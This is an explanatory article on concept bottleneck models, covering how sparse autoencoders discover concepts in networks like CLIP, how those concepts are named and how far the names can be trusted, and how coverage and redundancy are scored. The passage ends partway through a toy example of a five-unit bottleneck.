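# Concept bottlenecks built from automatically discovered and named concepts, and how far the names can be trusted

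## Concept bottleneck models and the move from listed to discovered concepts

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a classifier that first scores a set of human-readable concepts, such as "black wings" or "bone spur", and then predicts its answer from those scores alone. The layer that holds the scores is the bottleneck. Researchers build CBMs because it is hard to interpret ordinary deep networks, whose internal layers hold hundreds or thousands of unlabelled numbers. The field has grown quickly. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *What's in the Bottle*, counted two CBM papers from 2020 and fifty from 2025 among the works they surveyed.

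In some newer CBMs, an algorithm finds the concepts inside a pretrained network, and a second automatic step names them. How far those names can be trusted is a separate question from how accurate the classifier is, and it is less settled.

### The original model and its labels

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the name, though not the idea, and wrote the model as f(g(x)). The function g maps an input x, such as an x-ray, to a vector of k concept scores, and f maps that vector to the prediction. Almost any network can be turned into a concept bottleneck model (CBM) by resizing one of its layers to k units, one per concept, and adding a training penalty that pushes each unit towards the label of its concept.

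The penalty needs concept labels, which are expensive to collect because someone has to record the value of every concept for each training image, in addition to the right answer. Koh and colleagues used two datasets that already had these labels. One held 36,369 data points from knee x-rays. The task was to grade the severity of osteoarthritis, and radiologists had also assessed ten features such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The other held 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes. The attribute labels were noisy, so the team replaced them with a majority vote for each species. If most crows in the data had black wings, every crow was labeled black-winged.

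The bottleneck had little effect on accuracy. On the x-rays, the best CBMs had a slightly lower error than an ordinary network (0.418 against 0.441, on a grade from 0 to 3). On the birds, the best CBM got the species wrong 19.9% of the time, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network.

The design was attractive because a person could inspect the scores and correct them. If a radiologist sees a high score for "bone spur" but recognises the supposed spur as an imaging artefact, they can overwrite the score and let f recompute the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing the model's concept scores with the recorded values. Correcting two of the ten x-ray concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

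Correcting a concept's value helps only if the unit tracks that concept. In a variant that put far more weight on the grade than on the concepts during training, supplying the true concept values made the predictions slightly worse. A correction also changes only a number inside the model, not the patient. In a hypothetical example from Koh and colleagues, swelling predicts arthritis very well without causing it, so correcting the swelling score can improve the prediction even though reducing the swelling would do nothing for the disease.

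### Lists written by language models

Most tasks have no concept labels, and Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, say the human labour of adding them keeps the original approach from scaling. Around 2022 and 2023, pretrained models took over the annotators' work, with a language model generating the list of concepts and CLIP scoring how strongly each one applied to an image.

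CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, that map their inputs to vectors in a shared space. OpenAI trained it on images paired with captions, pulling each image's vector towards that of its own caption and away from those of other images' captions, so that a photograph of a dog ends up near the text "a dog". The dot product of two vectors, or the cosine of the angle between them, then measures how well a phrase fits an image. This makes it possible to score an image for "striped" by encoding the word, without training a detector for it. However, CLIP returns a score for every phrase, including phrases that no photograph could confirm.

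*Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) introduced LaBo, which builds its concept list with GPT-3, a large language model. The team asked GPT-3 to describe, for example, what an axolotl looks like, and collected 500 sentences for each class. They split the sentences into shorter phrases, deleted the class names, and ran a selection step that favoured phrases that fit few classes and together covered much of what GPT-3 had written. CLIP scored how well each remaining phrase matched an image, and a linear classifier predicted the class from those scores. With one training image per class, LaBo averaged 63.4% accuracy over eleven datasets, against 51.7% for a plain linear classifier on CLIP's image vectors. With full training sets, the plain classifier was slightly ahead, 87.4% to 85.7%. Label-free CBM, from 2023, also took its concept list from a language model, and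 used CLIP to align the units of other backbones (the pretrained networks whose activations a CBM reads) with the listed concepts.

The language model writes its list without access to the images or to the network that must recognise the concepts. Some of the concepts it lists are wrong for the task. For example, when prompted naively about the flower "bird of paradise", GPT-3 gave facts about birds. Others are true but can't be seen in an image. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, found that a language model had listed "warm to the touch" as a concept for photographs of skin lesions, along with "medical report", which appeared nowhere in the data. Even when a person can see a concept in an image, the backbone may not have learned to detect it, and the score under that name then measures something else.

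Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Bottleneck with Visual Concept Filtering for Explainable Medical Image Classification*, tried to remove non-visual phrases from such lists for skin lesions. Their filter measures how much a phrase's CLIP score varies from image to image, on the reasoning that a phrase with the same score everywhere describes nothing in the pictures. Phrases like "may not become apparent for years" ranked at the bottom. But "nose, ears, lips, and hands" ranked in the top five, even though it lists places where lesions grow rather than a property of the lesions themselves.

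With one training image per class, the filter raised LaBo's accuracy from 36.5% to 53.2%. With the full training set, it raised accuracy only from 80.8% to 81.0%. Given enough labelled images, the classifier did about as well with the unfiltered phrases as with the filtered ones, so good accuracy is no evidence that the words in the bottleneck make sense.

### Discovering first and naming afterwards

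In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) found concepts in CLIP's image encoder first and named them afterwards, instead of starting from a list. They used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary vector belongs to one unit, and the units form the bottleneck. They named each unit automatically with whichever of the 20,000 most frequent English words had the CLIP text vector closest to the unit's dictionary vector. They then trained a linear classifier on the units' activations. The same frozen bottleneck, used for four datasets, usually matched or beat models with concept lists made for the task. On Places365, a collection of scene photographs, it reached 53.5% accuracy with the smaller CLIP backbone, compared with 49.0% for Label-free CBM.

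Rao and colleagues call their concepts task-agnostic, meaning that they found and named them without the labels, classes or images of the task the classifier would later perform. The discovery images, the vocabulary and the backbone can all be task-agnostic in this sense. The images can be any large collection; Rao and colleagues used CC3M, a set of captioned web images, and needed no labels from it. The vocabulary can be general English. The backbone can be a general-purpose model, but it must have a matching text encoder, because the method names each unit by its nearest text vector. De Santis and colleagues object that this requirement ties the method to CLIP.

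The final classifier must still be trained for each task. Learning how much the "street" unit should count towards "crosswalk" requires images labelled "crosswalk". The shared bottleneck also does better on some tasks than on others. Rao and colleagues suggest that it suits Places365 because scenes are full of the ordinary objects that CC3M covers well. On CIFAR100, a set of small images in a hundred classes, LaBo's purpose-made list scored 69.1% with the smaller backbone, compared with 67.5% for the shared bottleneck.

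Discovered concepts can also be specific to a task. De Santis and colleagues extract concepts with an SAE too, but from the network they want to explain, such as one trained to tell bird species apart. They run the SAE on that network's training images and have GPT-4.1, a model that accepts images, name each unit from examples.

Knab and colleagues separate what a concept means from how the model detects it. With listed concepts, the meaning is fixed first and a detector is then found for it, whereas discovery reverses this order. Mahajan (2026), in *Discover-then-name*, a short account of the method by one of its lead authors, presents this as a gain because the bottleneck then reflects what the network has learned. But discovered units also lack a record to check their names against. In the original CBM, "bone spur" meant what radiologists had recorded, so anyone could count how often the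 unit disagreed with them. De Santis and colleagues call the name of a discovered unit "only a hypothesis". It is also harder to say what correcting the unit would mean when nobody has defined its right value.

### What a reader takes from one explanation

In one example, the Discover-then-Name model correctly labels a photograph "crosswalk". The explanation lists the names of the concepts that contributed most to the prediction: street +1.26, intersection +0.75, chinatown +0.70, sunlight +0.48.

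Each number is a contribution, which is the unit's activation on this image multiplied by the classifier's learned weight from that unit to the class. The +1.26 beside "street" could come from an activation of 2.1 and a weight of 0.6, or from an activation of 0.63 and a weight of 2, and the printed line looks the same either way. The classifier adds up the contributions of all its units for each class and outputs the class with the highest total. The four contributions shown add up to 3.19.

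Most people will take the line to mean that the model called this a crosswalk because there is a street, an intersection, something of Chinatown and some sunlight. That reading combines four claims.

1. The unit responds to one thing.
2. The name describes that thing.
3. The classifier relies on that thing.
4. The reader can predict the model from the explanation.

Any of them can fail while the others look fine.

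The raw units of a neural network often respond to several unrelated things, which is the main reason for using an SAE. An SAE helps, but some of its units still respond to more than one thing. Rao and colleagues showed people the images on which various units responded most strongly and asked whether the images had something in common. Ratings were much better for SAE units than for CLIP's raw ones, and they dropped for the units whose dictionary vector lay far from any word. Because people saw only the images with the strongest responses, a unit named "street" could also respond more weakly to conveyor belts, and the name would still fit every image they checked.

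The name can be wrong even when the unit is perfectly consistent, and the same raters found such cases. Part of the cause is the vocabulary. When Rao and colleagues removed "bridge" from the word list, two units that responded to bridges became "prague" and "lisbon". The "chinatown" in the crosswalk explanation may well be a similar stand-in, the nearest available word for a dense shopping street that isn't in a Chinatown. Averaged over all crosswalk images, the leading concepts for the class include "aix", "williamsburg" and "vail", which supports this reading. In another example, the largest contribution to the prediction "bee eater" (a bird) is "gentoo", a species of penguin, at +3.44. Presumably the unit responds to some trait that birds share, but the explanation doesn't show which one.

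The classifier relies on the "street" unit, because it computes its output only from units like this one. But it relies on streets themselves only if streets drive the unit, and the unit can be right about streets by responding to something that tends to accompany them. Sinha and Zhang describe two tests of what drives the units in CBMs with human-labelled concepts. Margeloiu and colleagues mapped which pixels influenced each concept score and found that the maps included background as well as the part of the image that showed the concept. Raman and colleagues masked the part that showed the concept, and the models still output values for the concept.

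Koh and colleagues pasted birds onto new backgrounds, matching each species to one type of scene in training and reshuffling the matches at test time. Their CBMs had an error rate of about 48%, against 63% for the ordinary network. But the CBMs' concept errors were roughly double those on normal photographs, around 7% against 3%, so the units for wings and beaks had probably learned to rely partly on the background. De Santis and colleagues say that all CBMs still lack a systematic way to check whether a model has learned a concept as intended or through a spurious correlation.

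Suppose that the "street" unit responds only to streets, that streets cause the response, and that the same is true of the other three units. Predictions based on these four lines can still be wrong, because the lines are a small part of the sum. If sixty more units were active and each contributed +0.10, they would add 6.0, nearly twice what the reader sees. De Santis and colleagues describe explanations in which the most important concepts contribute much less than all the others combined. They attribute this to leakage, which is information that reaches the classifier through the concept scores but isn't part of what the names mean.

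The line also omits the competing classes. The model predicts the class with the highest total, and streets probably count towards several kinds of urban scene, so a reader would also need the contributions to the runner-up. Someone who imagines the same photograph on an overcast day could correctly subtract 0.48 from the total for "crosswalk" and still not know which class the model would choose.

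## Discovering candidate concepts without task labels

Whether a unit responds to only one concept depends on where the unit comes from. The obvious candidates are the network's own neurons. A neuron is one of the numbers a layer computes, usually a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs passed through a simple nonlinear function. If each neuron in a layer responded to only one concept, such as stripes or water, the layer would already be a concept bottleneck, and its neurons would only need names.

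Many neurons don't seem to behave that way. The standard example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. No single name seems to fit them, and a classifier that gives this neuron a positive weight towards "tabby cat" will raise the "tabby cat" score whenever the picture contains a car. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) recounts that polysemantic neurons were a major barrier to the first attempt to reverse-engineer that network.

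Most researchers came to explain neurons that respond to many unrelated concepts by superposition. A 1,000-dimensional space has room for only 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular. A network with more concepts than neurons can therefore represent each concept as its own direction, spread over many neurons, with a little interference between concepts. This works as long as only a few of the concepts are present in any one input. Each neuron then takes part in representing many concepts, which makes it hard to interpret on its own.

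As *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out, neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition, because a network with enough neurons for all its concepts could still store them along directions that don't line up with single neurons. Rotating the axes would then be enough to separate the concepts, whereas under superposition the bottleneck must have more units than the layer has neurons.

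### How a sparse autoencoder separates concepts

An SAE tries to recover those directions by learning to copy activations through a wide layer in which few units are on at once. Its encoder takes an activation a, a list of d numbers from the backbone, and computes h scores from it, where h is several times larger than d. Each score is a weighted sum of the d numbers. A ReLU, the function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, then gives the units' activations:

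z = ReLU(E a)

The decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up the h dictionary vectors p, each multiplied by the activation of its unit:

â = z₁p₁ + z₂p₂ + … + zₕpₕ

Training adjusts the encoder weights E and the dictionary vectors together to make this loss small:

L = ‖â − a‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₕ)

The first term is the squared distance between the rebuilt activation and the original. The second is an L1 penalty on the total activation of the units, weighted by λ. The loss uses no labels because the activation is its own target, so training can use any large set of images.

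As a toy example, suppose a backbone outputs only two numbers but has learned three concepts: stripes along the direction (1, 0), water along (−0.5, 0.87) and wheels along (−0.5, −0.87). These are unit vectors 120 degrees apart. An image with water at strength 2 produces the activation (−1, 1.73), and one with wheels at strength 2 produces (−1, −1.73). The first neuron is −1 in both cases, while the second goes up for water and down for wheels. Neither neuron corresponds to a single concept, so a one-word name would not fit either of them.

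An SAE can use the three directions as both its dictionary vectors and its encoder weights. An image with stripes at strength 2 has the activation (2, 0) on the two neurons. The encoder's scores for stripes, water and wheels are 2, −1 and −1, and the ReLU turns them into 2, 0 and 0, so of the SAE's three units, only the one for stripes is active. The decoder returns 2 × (1, 0), which is exactly the original activation.

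The reconstruction term alone would not have chosen this answer. The three dictionary vectors add up to zero, so the activations 3, 1 and 1 rebuild (2, 0) just as perfectly, and someone reading them would think the image contained some water and some wheels. The penalty settles it, since 3, 1 and 1 cost 5λ and 2, 0 and 0 cost 2λ. (Training usually fixes the length of the dictionary vectors. Otherwise the SAE could dodge the charge by making the vectors longer and the activations smaller.)

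The penalty makes the SAE understate every concept it detects. With λ at 0.1, the loss for the stripes image is lowest when the unit's activation is 1.95 rather than 2. With λ at 4 or above, it is lowest when the unit's activation is zero, so the SAE misses the stripes entirely. Raising λ leaves fewer concepts active but makes the reconstruction less accurate, as Rao and colleagues found when they varied it for CLIP.

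Concepts that appear together are harder to recover. If stripes and water are both present at strength 2, the activation is (1, 1.73), the three encoder scores are 1, 1 and −2, and the decoder rebuilds only half of the original. If the two nearly always appear together in the training images, a single unit pointing along (0.5, 0.87) could rebuild the activation perfectly with a sparsity penalty of 2λ, while separate units for stripes and water would need 4λ. The loss is therefore lower with the merged unit. A person might call that unit "striped water" or might not recognise it as a concept at all, and the loss would be the same either way. Rao and colleagues say that sparsity doesn't guarantee units that match human concepts, but they report that it often produces them.

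If a unit's encoder score is negative for every training image, its ReLU always outputs zero. The gradient is then zero too, so training can't update the unit's weights, and the unit normally stays "dead". The usual remedy is resampling, which resets dead units during training so that they respond to inputs the SAE reconstructs poorly. Rao and colleagues resampled every ten epochs (passes through the training data) out of 200, but still had to filter out units that did not activate when they later matched their units to a set of scene attributes.

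Dead units, which never respond to anything, matter more here than in an ordinary network because they get names too. Discover-then-Name picks names by comparing dictionary vectors with words, and a dead unit still has a dictionary vector. The number of names is therefore only an upper limit on the number of working concepts.

### The set-up in Discover-then-Name

Rao and colleagues trained an SAE on the vectors that CLIP's image encoder outputs for whole images in CC3M. In the smaller of their main backbones, each vector has 1,024 numbers, and the SAE has eight times as many units, 8,192. To choose the settings, they trained SAEs with three widths and five values of λ, among other variations, and kept the one whose rebuilt vectors worked best for zero-shot classification on ImageNet. In zero-shot classification, CLIP compares an image's vector with the text vector for each class name and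 picks the closest, with no training on the classes. If the rebuilt vectors are still closest to the right class names, the SAE has kept the information CLIP needs to classify the images.

The winning SAE had the widest dictionary and the smallest λ of those tested. This is expected, because the test measures how much information survives and does not reward short lists of concepts. Someone who cared most about readable explanations might well have picked a different SAE from the same set.

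The test also makes the method slightly less task-agnostic than its name suggests, because it uses ImageNet's labels and ImageNet was one of the four tasks on which Rao and colleagues later evaluated the bottleneck. The effect is probably small. When they instead chose a separate SAE for each task by its accuracy on held-out data, accuracy rose from 72.9% to 73.2% on ImageNet and from 67.5% to 69.2% on CIFAR100. Most of the gap to LaBo's purpose-made list on CIFAR100 therefore came from choosing the SAE on a different task.

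The concepts an SAE can find depend on its training images. Rao and colleagues did not find very fine-grained concepts, such as the parts of a bird's body, which they attribute to the size and nature of CC3M. They suggest training an SAE with hundreds of thousands or millions of units on a dataset closer to CLIP's own training data. More images would not remove associations the backbone learned in training, however, because an SAE reproduces the backbone's activations. In one of their examples, the "plane" unit was active for a photograph of an airport terminal. If CLIP has learned to associate airports with planes, even a perfect SAE will reproduce that association under the name "plane".

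### Clusters, factors and word lists

Older methods of finding concepts follow the same pattern. *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur and colleagues, 2025), drawing on earlier work by Thomas Fel and others, presents them all as one problem. The activations of many images form the rows of a matrix A, and the goal is to find a coefficient matrix U and a dictionary matrix C whose product UC is as close to A as possible. The methods differ in the constraints they place on U and C.

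K-means clustering assigns each image to exactly one dictionary entry, so a photograph of a dog on a beach must go in a dog cluster, a beach cluster or a cluster for dogs on beaches. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds only directions at right angles to each other, so in the toy case it could find at most two directions for the three concepts. Non-negative matrix factorisation can combine several entries, but only by adding them. This often gives readable parts, but it requires activations that are never negative, which rules out CLIP's output vectors. SAEs use sparse, non-negative coefficients that a single encoder layer can compute, and they can have many more entries than the activation has dimensions.

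Schrodi and colleagues applied CRAFT, a version of non-negative matrix factorisation, to networks already trained for the task, such as a bird-species classifier for bird photographs. They set the number of concepts at between half and five times the number of classes. An image's score for a concept is the cosine of the angle between the image's activation and the concept's vector.

Unlike SAE activations, these scores are hardly ever exactly zero, so without a further step nearly every concept affects nearly every decision, whether or not it is visible in the image. Schrodi and colleagues therefore added a selection step that keeps only the highest scores for each image and sets the rest to zero. On ImageNet this cut the number of concepts in use from 3,000 to an average of 42 per image. They found the step necessary even though the classifier already had a penalty on its weights, because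 that penalty limits how many concepts each class uses but not how many are active at once across all the classes.

They also checked whether concepts follow what is in the picture. When they removed the saw blade from a photograph, the photograph's score for the saw-blade concept fell from about 0.5 to about 0.25, as expected if the concept tracks the blade. The remaining 0.25 is hard to interpret, because this kind of score could be above zero even for an image with no connection to saws. Their figures identify each concept by a number, such as 1985, and show the image crops that match it best, so the viewer has to name the concept.

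The factorisation is unsupervised because it uses no concept labels, but it is not task-agnostic. The network it decomposes learned its features from the task's class labels, and the number of concepts depends on the number of classes. A new task therefore needs a new network and a new dictionary. The same is true of the SAEs that De Santis and colleagues train on the classifier they want to explain. A task-specific dictionary is an advantage when only one task matters, because it can contain the bird parts that a general one lacks.

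SpLiCE, which Usha Bhalla and colleagues published in 2024, uses a fixed list of common words instead of a learned dictionary. It takes the CLIP text vector of each word and rebuilds an image's vector as a sum of a few of them, which it selects by solving a small optimisation problem for each image. SpLiCE is as task-agnostic as Discover-then-Name, perhaps more so, because it has no discovery images to choose. Every unit also has a name from the start. The drawback is that when CLIP represents something that no word on the list matches, SpLiCE spreads it over nearby words. Discover-then-Name can give an unusual direction its own unit, even if the unit's name is wrong.

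The usual approach for text classifiers is closer to the older CBMs. CT-CBM (2025) uses a small language model to propose and label concepts in the task's own texts, then adds concepts to the bottleneck in rounds, favouring those that matter to the classification and that the model can detect. Nobody has to list concepts or label examples by hand, but the concepts are not task-agnostic, because they come from the task's texts and are chosen to suit the classifier.

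### Whether another run would find the same concepts

The concepts an SAE discovers appear to depend partly on the random seed used in training, so they are not a fixed set that any competent search would find. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained SAEs on the same data and the same layer of Llama 3 8B, a language model, and changed only the seed, which sets the starting weights. With 131,000 units, only about 30% of the features were shared across seeds. SAEs with a ReLU and an L1 penalty, the kind Rao and colleagues used, were more stable than a newer kind that keeps a fixed number of units active, but still not fully stable. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

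The toy case suggests why the concepts a model learns depend on where training starts. If there are more concepts than units, some have to share a unit or go missing, and several different compromises can have almost the same loss. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes the same problem between research groups, where teams that used dictionaries of this sort to map the same language model got different maps.

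For a bottleneck, this means that two teams could start with the same copy of CLIP, the same images and the same method, and get different lists of concepts with about the same accuracy. One team's explanation of a crosswalk might begin with "street" and the other's with a unit for painted lines on tarmac. Each explanation would correctly describe that team's classifier, but neither would give the only reason that CLIP's vector for the image looks like a crosswalk. A reader who saw only one of them could not tell this.

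Some of the disagreement may arise because SAEs are designed on an assumption that doesn't fit every concept, namely that a concept is a direction and a larger step along it means more of the concept. In 2024 Joshua Engels and colleagues showed that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. No single direction can represent "day of the week" there, because the day depends on position around the circle. Researchers call a curved set of points like this a manifold. An SAE can cover the circle only with several units, each responding to one stretch, and the number of stretches depends on the SAE's width.

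Continuous properties of images, such as the hue of a colour or the angle of an edge, may also be split across several discovered concepts. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* hints at this for curves. Earlier work had found neurons in that network that each detected curves at a particular angle, with gaps between the angles they covered. SAEs found more curve detectors, which filled some of the gaps. They also split some polysemantic neurons into simpler parts, which is the standard argument for using them. But nothing about curves determines how many detectors there should be, and a name like "curve" would be the same for all of them.

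An SAE can also produce readable-looking units from a network with random weights, so looking readable is weak evidence that a unit reflects anything the network learned.

### The case that neurons were readable after all

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* disputed the reason for using SAEs. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for the jumbled neurons of InceptionV1, though he had helped establish that explanation. He attributes the jumble to flaws in the network's design, made worse by weak tools. After he retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later design improvements, 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

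Cammarata also re-examined the neuron that responds to cat faces and car fronts and concluded that it detects V shapes. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that the neuron also fires for V-shaped flames and fox faces, and that rounded shapes push its activation in the opposite direction. He thinks apparent polysemanticity is often "more a claim about the observer than the neuron".

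His figures for language models are less tidy. In Qwen3-32B, an open model, he estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related ones and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so the positive and negative sides count separately. In 2023 a project he started at OpenAI had found 1.7% of neurons interpretable in GPT-2 XL, an older model. *I Can See Everything*, a long commentary on the essay, objects that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata has since re-examined GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. Because the network is the same, the rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from the tools and from what counts as one meaning, but how much each contributes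 is disputed.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay's idea of a single meaning is too loose. Cammarata admits that the percentages change with the threshold. One of his examples is a language-model neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then also "do it yourself". He counts this as ordinary growth into related meanings, and he may be right about how the network learned it. But a bottleneck would need a name for the neuron, and "iy" would be a bad name because it leaves out "do it yourself".

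Other groups have backed parts of the claim with experiments. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that the neurons in a transformer's MLP blocks, the layers that process each token separately, are as sparse a set of units as SAE features. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in one language model on each pass, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents describe each neuron. Using only the description, a second model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easy test, because even a vague description is enough to tell a passage about the Titanic from a recipe. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

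inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, ran the switching-off test on 23 open models, because Tigges and colleagues had taken their sparsity figures from a single one. Holding the allowed rise in loss at 2.9%, this pseudonymous author found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In the Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the count per token grew about twentyfold. A person who wants to read an explanation has to get through the count.

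In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026, Anthropic) studied what a neuron adds to the model's output instead of what makes it fire. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One of their example neurons looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, because it fires both on text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on text asking who wrote one of the Gospels. In both cases, it adds the name "John" to the output.

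If these results extend to image networks, some classifiers may not need the dictionary that Schrodi and colleagues train. When a classifier's last layer feeds directly into the class scores, readable neurons in that layer would already make the network close to a CBM. Everyone who used that network would have the same neurons, which would remove the seed problem, and without an SAE there would be no dead units or reconstruction error. Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 is the best evidence that such networks are possible. Its units would still need names, and "V shape" shows that the right name may be a phrase missing from a list of single words.

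Discover-then-Name would gain much less, because it starts from the 1,024 coordinates of CLIP's shared image and text space, not from MLP neurons. CLIP's training compares vectors only by the angles between them. Applying the same rotation to every image and text vector would leave all the scores unchanged, so training gives a concept little reason to line up with any one coordinate. This is enough to explain why people in Rao and colleagues' study found the raw CLIP units much less consistent than the SAE's, even if every MLP neuron in the network were perfectly readable. Using CLIP's neurons would require going deeper into the encoder, where a neuron has no vector in the text space to compare directly with words.

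Using neurons could also reduce accuracy. In a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) picked out neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A CBM might recover much of the difference by training a classifier on many neurons.

Weak activations would remain a problem. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that also activates weakly on stories of other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. He thinks this is fine because the strong activations show what the neuron is for. But a linear classifier multiplies weak activations by the same weight as strong ones, so the explanation for a text about a steam engine would include a small amount of "Titanic".

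## Scoring a concept set for coverage and redundancy

An SAE with 8,192 units gives a bottleneck of up to 8,192 entries, which is far more than anyone will read and may still lack concepts a particular task needs. *Enhancing Interpretable Image Classification Through LLM Agents and Conditional Concept Bottleneck Models* (Jiang, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes existing concept lists as either redundant or short on coverage. Researchers score both faults, but "coverage" and "redundancy" each refer to several different measurements, and a concept set can do well on one measurement and badly on another.

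### Coverage of the backbone and of the task

The usual score for how well an SAE covers the backbone is explained variance. If a is an activation, â the SAE's rebuilt version of it and ā the average activation over all inputs, then

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖a − â‖²) / (average of ‖a − ā‖²)

A perfect copy scores 1. An SAE that does no better than outputting the average every time scores 0.

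This score weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it. If the images differ mainly in lighting and background, an SAE can score well by capturing those. A faint colour that separates two kinds of skin lesion might account for only a thousandth of the variance, so an SAE that missed it would score almost as well.

Recovered loss measures how much the SAE's errors harm the network's own performance. A researcher runs the network with its original activations, then with the rebuilt ones in their place, then with zeros, and records the loss L each time:

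recovered loss = (L_zeros − L_rebuilt) / (L_zeros − L_original)

Suppose the three losses are 2.0, 2.4 and 10.0. The recovered loss is (10.0 − 2.4) / (10.0 − 2.0) = 0.95. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a network with one layer blanked out barely works, which makes zeros an easy baseline to beat. A rise from 2.0 to 2.4 would be large for a language model. The loss is also an average, so a concept that appears in one input out of 100,000 hardly affects it. Rao and colleagues applied the same idea to accuracy instead of loss when they chose their SAE by its zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet.

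Coverage of a task is a separate question. In 2020 Chih-Kuan Yeh and colleagues defined the completeness of a set of concepts for a trained classifier. They keep only the concept scores at some layer, learn the best function for turning those scores back into activations, and let the rest of the network finish the prediction:

completeness = (accuracy from concept scores − chance) / (accuracy of the whole network − chance)

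A concept set with no concept for buildings can still have a completeness of 1 for classifying bird species. A task-agnostic bottleneck therefore has a separate completeness score for each task.

High completeness doesn't show that the concepts are the right ones, because almost any directions, if there are enough of them, carry the information a classifier needs. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) built CBMs whose concepts were random letter strings such as "hboxpfschan". The CBMs with a purely linear path from backbone to class still scored above 85% on ImageNet100, a hundred-class subset of ImageNet.

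A stricter score compares the bottleneck with a teacher, an ordinary black-box classifier trained for the same task on the same backbone. It uses the teacher's outputs for every class, not just the winning one, and reproducing the teacher's mistakes raises the score. The score becomes meaningless when the concept set is too large. Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *ANYBOTTLE*, found that Discover-then-Name's 4,096 units explained close to 100% of the variance in a teacher's outputs, which they attributed to the size of the dictionary relative to the test sets. With more units than images, a linear fit can usually reproduce any outputs, even random numbers.

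### Ways that units duplicate each other

Two units can be redundant in their dictionary vectors, their activations, or their names. The cosine between the dictionary vectors measures how close to parallel they are, and the correlation between activations measures how consistently the units fire together. Names can be identical or synonymous, and are usually compared by the similarity of their text vectors.

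These measures can give different results partly because of feature splitting. When researchers train a larger SAE on the same activations, one unit of the smaller SAE often splits into several units that each cover part of its range. A "dog" unit might become one unit for dogs' faces, one for dogs on grass and one for puppies. This lowers the loss because a specialised vector reconstructs its own images more accurately, and each image still needs only one active unit. The new units tend to have similar dictionary vectors, because they share what dogs have in common, but they are seldom active together. Their activations would therefore show no redundancy, even though a reader might see "dog" three times in the list.

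Splitting can also leave gaps. If the vector of a "poodle" unit already contains the general dog direction, the SAE lowers its sparsity penalty by leaving the "dog" unit off whenever a poodle appears. David Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. The "dog" unit then responds to every dog except poodles, which its name doesn't indicate.

A common way to handle synonyms is to merge names whose similarity exceeds a threshold. One 2026 pipeline set the threshold at 0.98, which probably merges little beyond near-identical wording. A lower threshold would merge "street" and "road", but also pairs such as "left wing" and "right wing" that a classifier may need to keep apart.

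Merging units that share a name can also hide what the classifier does. Suppose two units named "curve" respond to curves at different angles and add +0.9 and −0.8 to a class's score. The merged entry would be "curve +0.1", and a reader would conclude that curves hardly matter.

### Five units scored each way

A made-up bottleneck with five units shows how far the scores can diverge. The "street" unit responds to ordinary streets, the "lisbon" unit to steep, narrow streets, and the "windscreen" unit to windscreens. The other two units are both named "wheel", but one responds to car wheels and the other to Ferris wheels.

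The backbone's activations have six dimensions. The dictionary vector for "street" is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) and the one for "lisbon" is (0.96, 0.28, 0, 0, 0, 0). The car wheel, windscreen and Ferris wheel units are the only ones on the third, fourth and fifth axes, respectively. The sixth axis represents the white stripes of a pedestrian crossing, and no unit covers it.

The test set has eight photographs, which show an ordinary street, a steep street, a car and a Ferris wheel, each once with a crossing and once without. Anything that has a unit activates that unit at strength 2, and a crossing adds 1 on the sixth axis.

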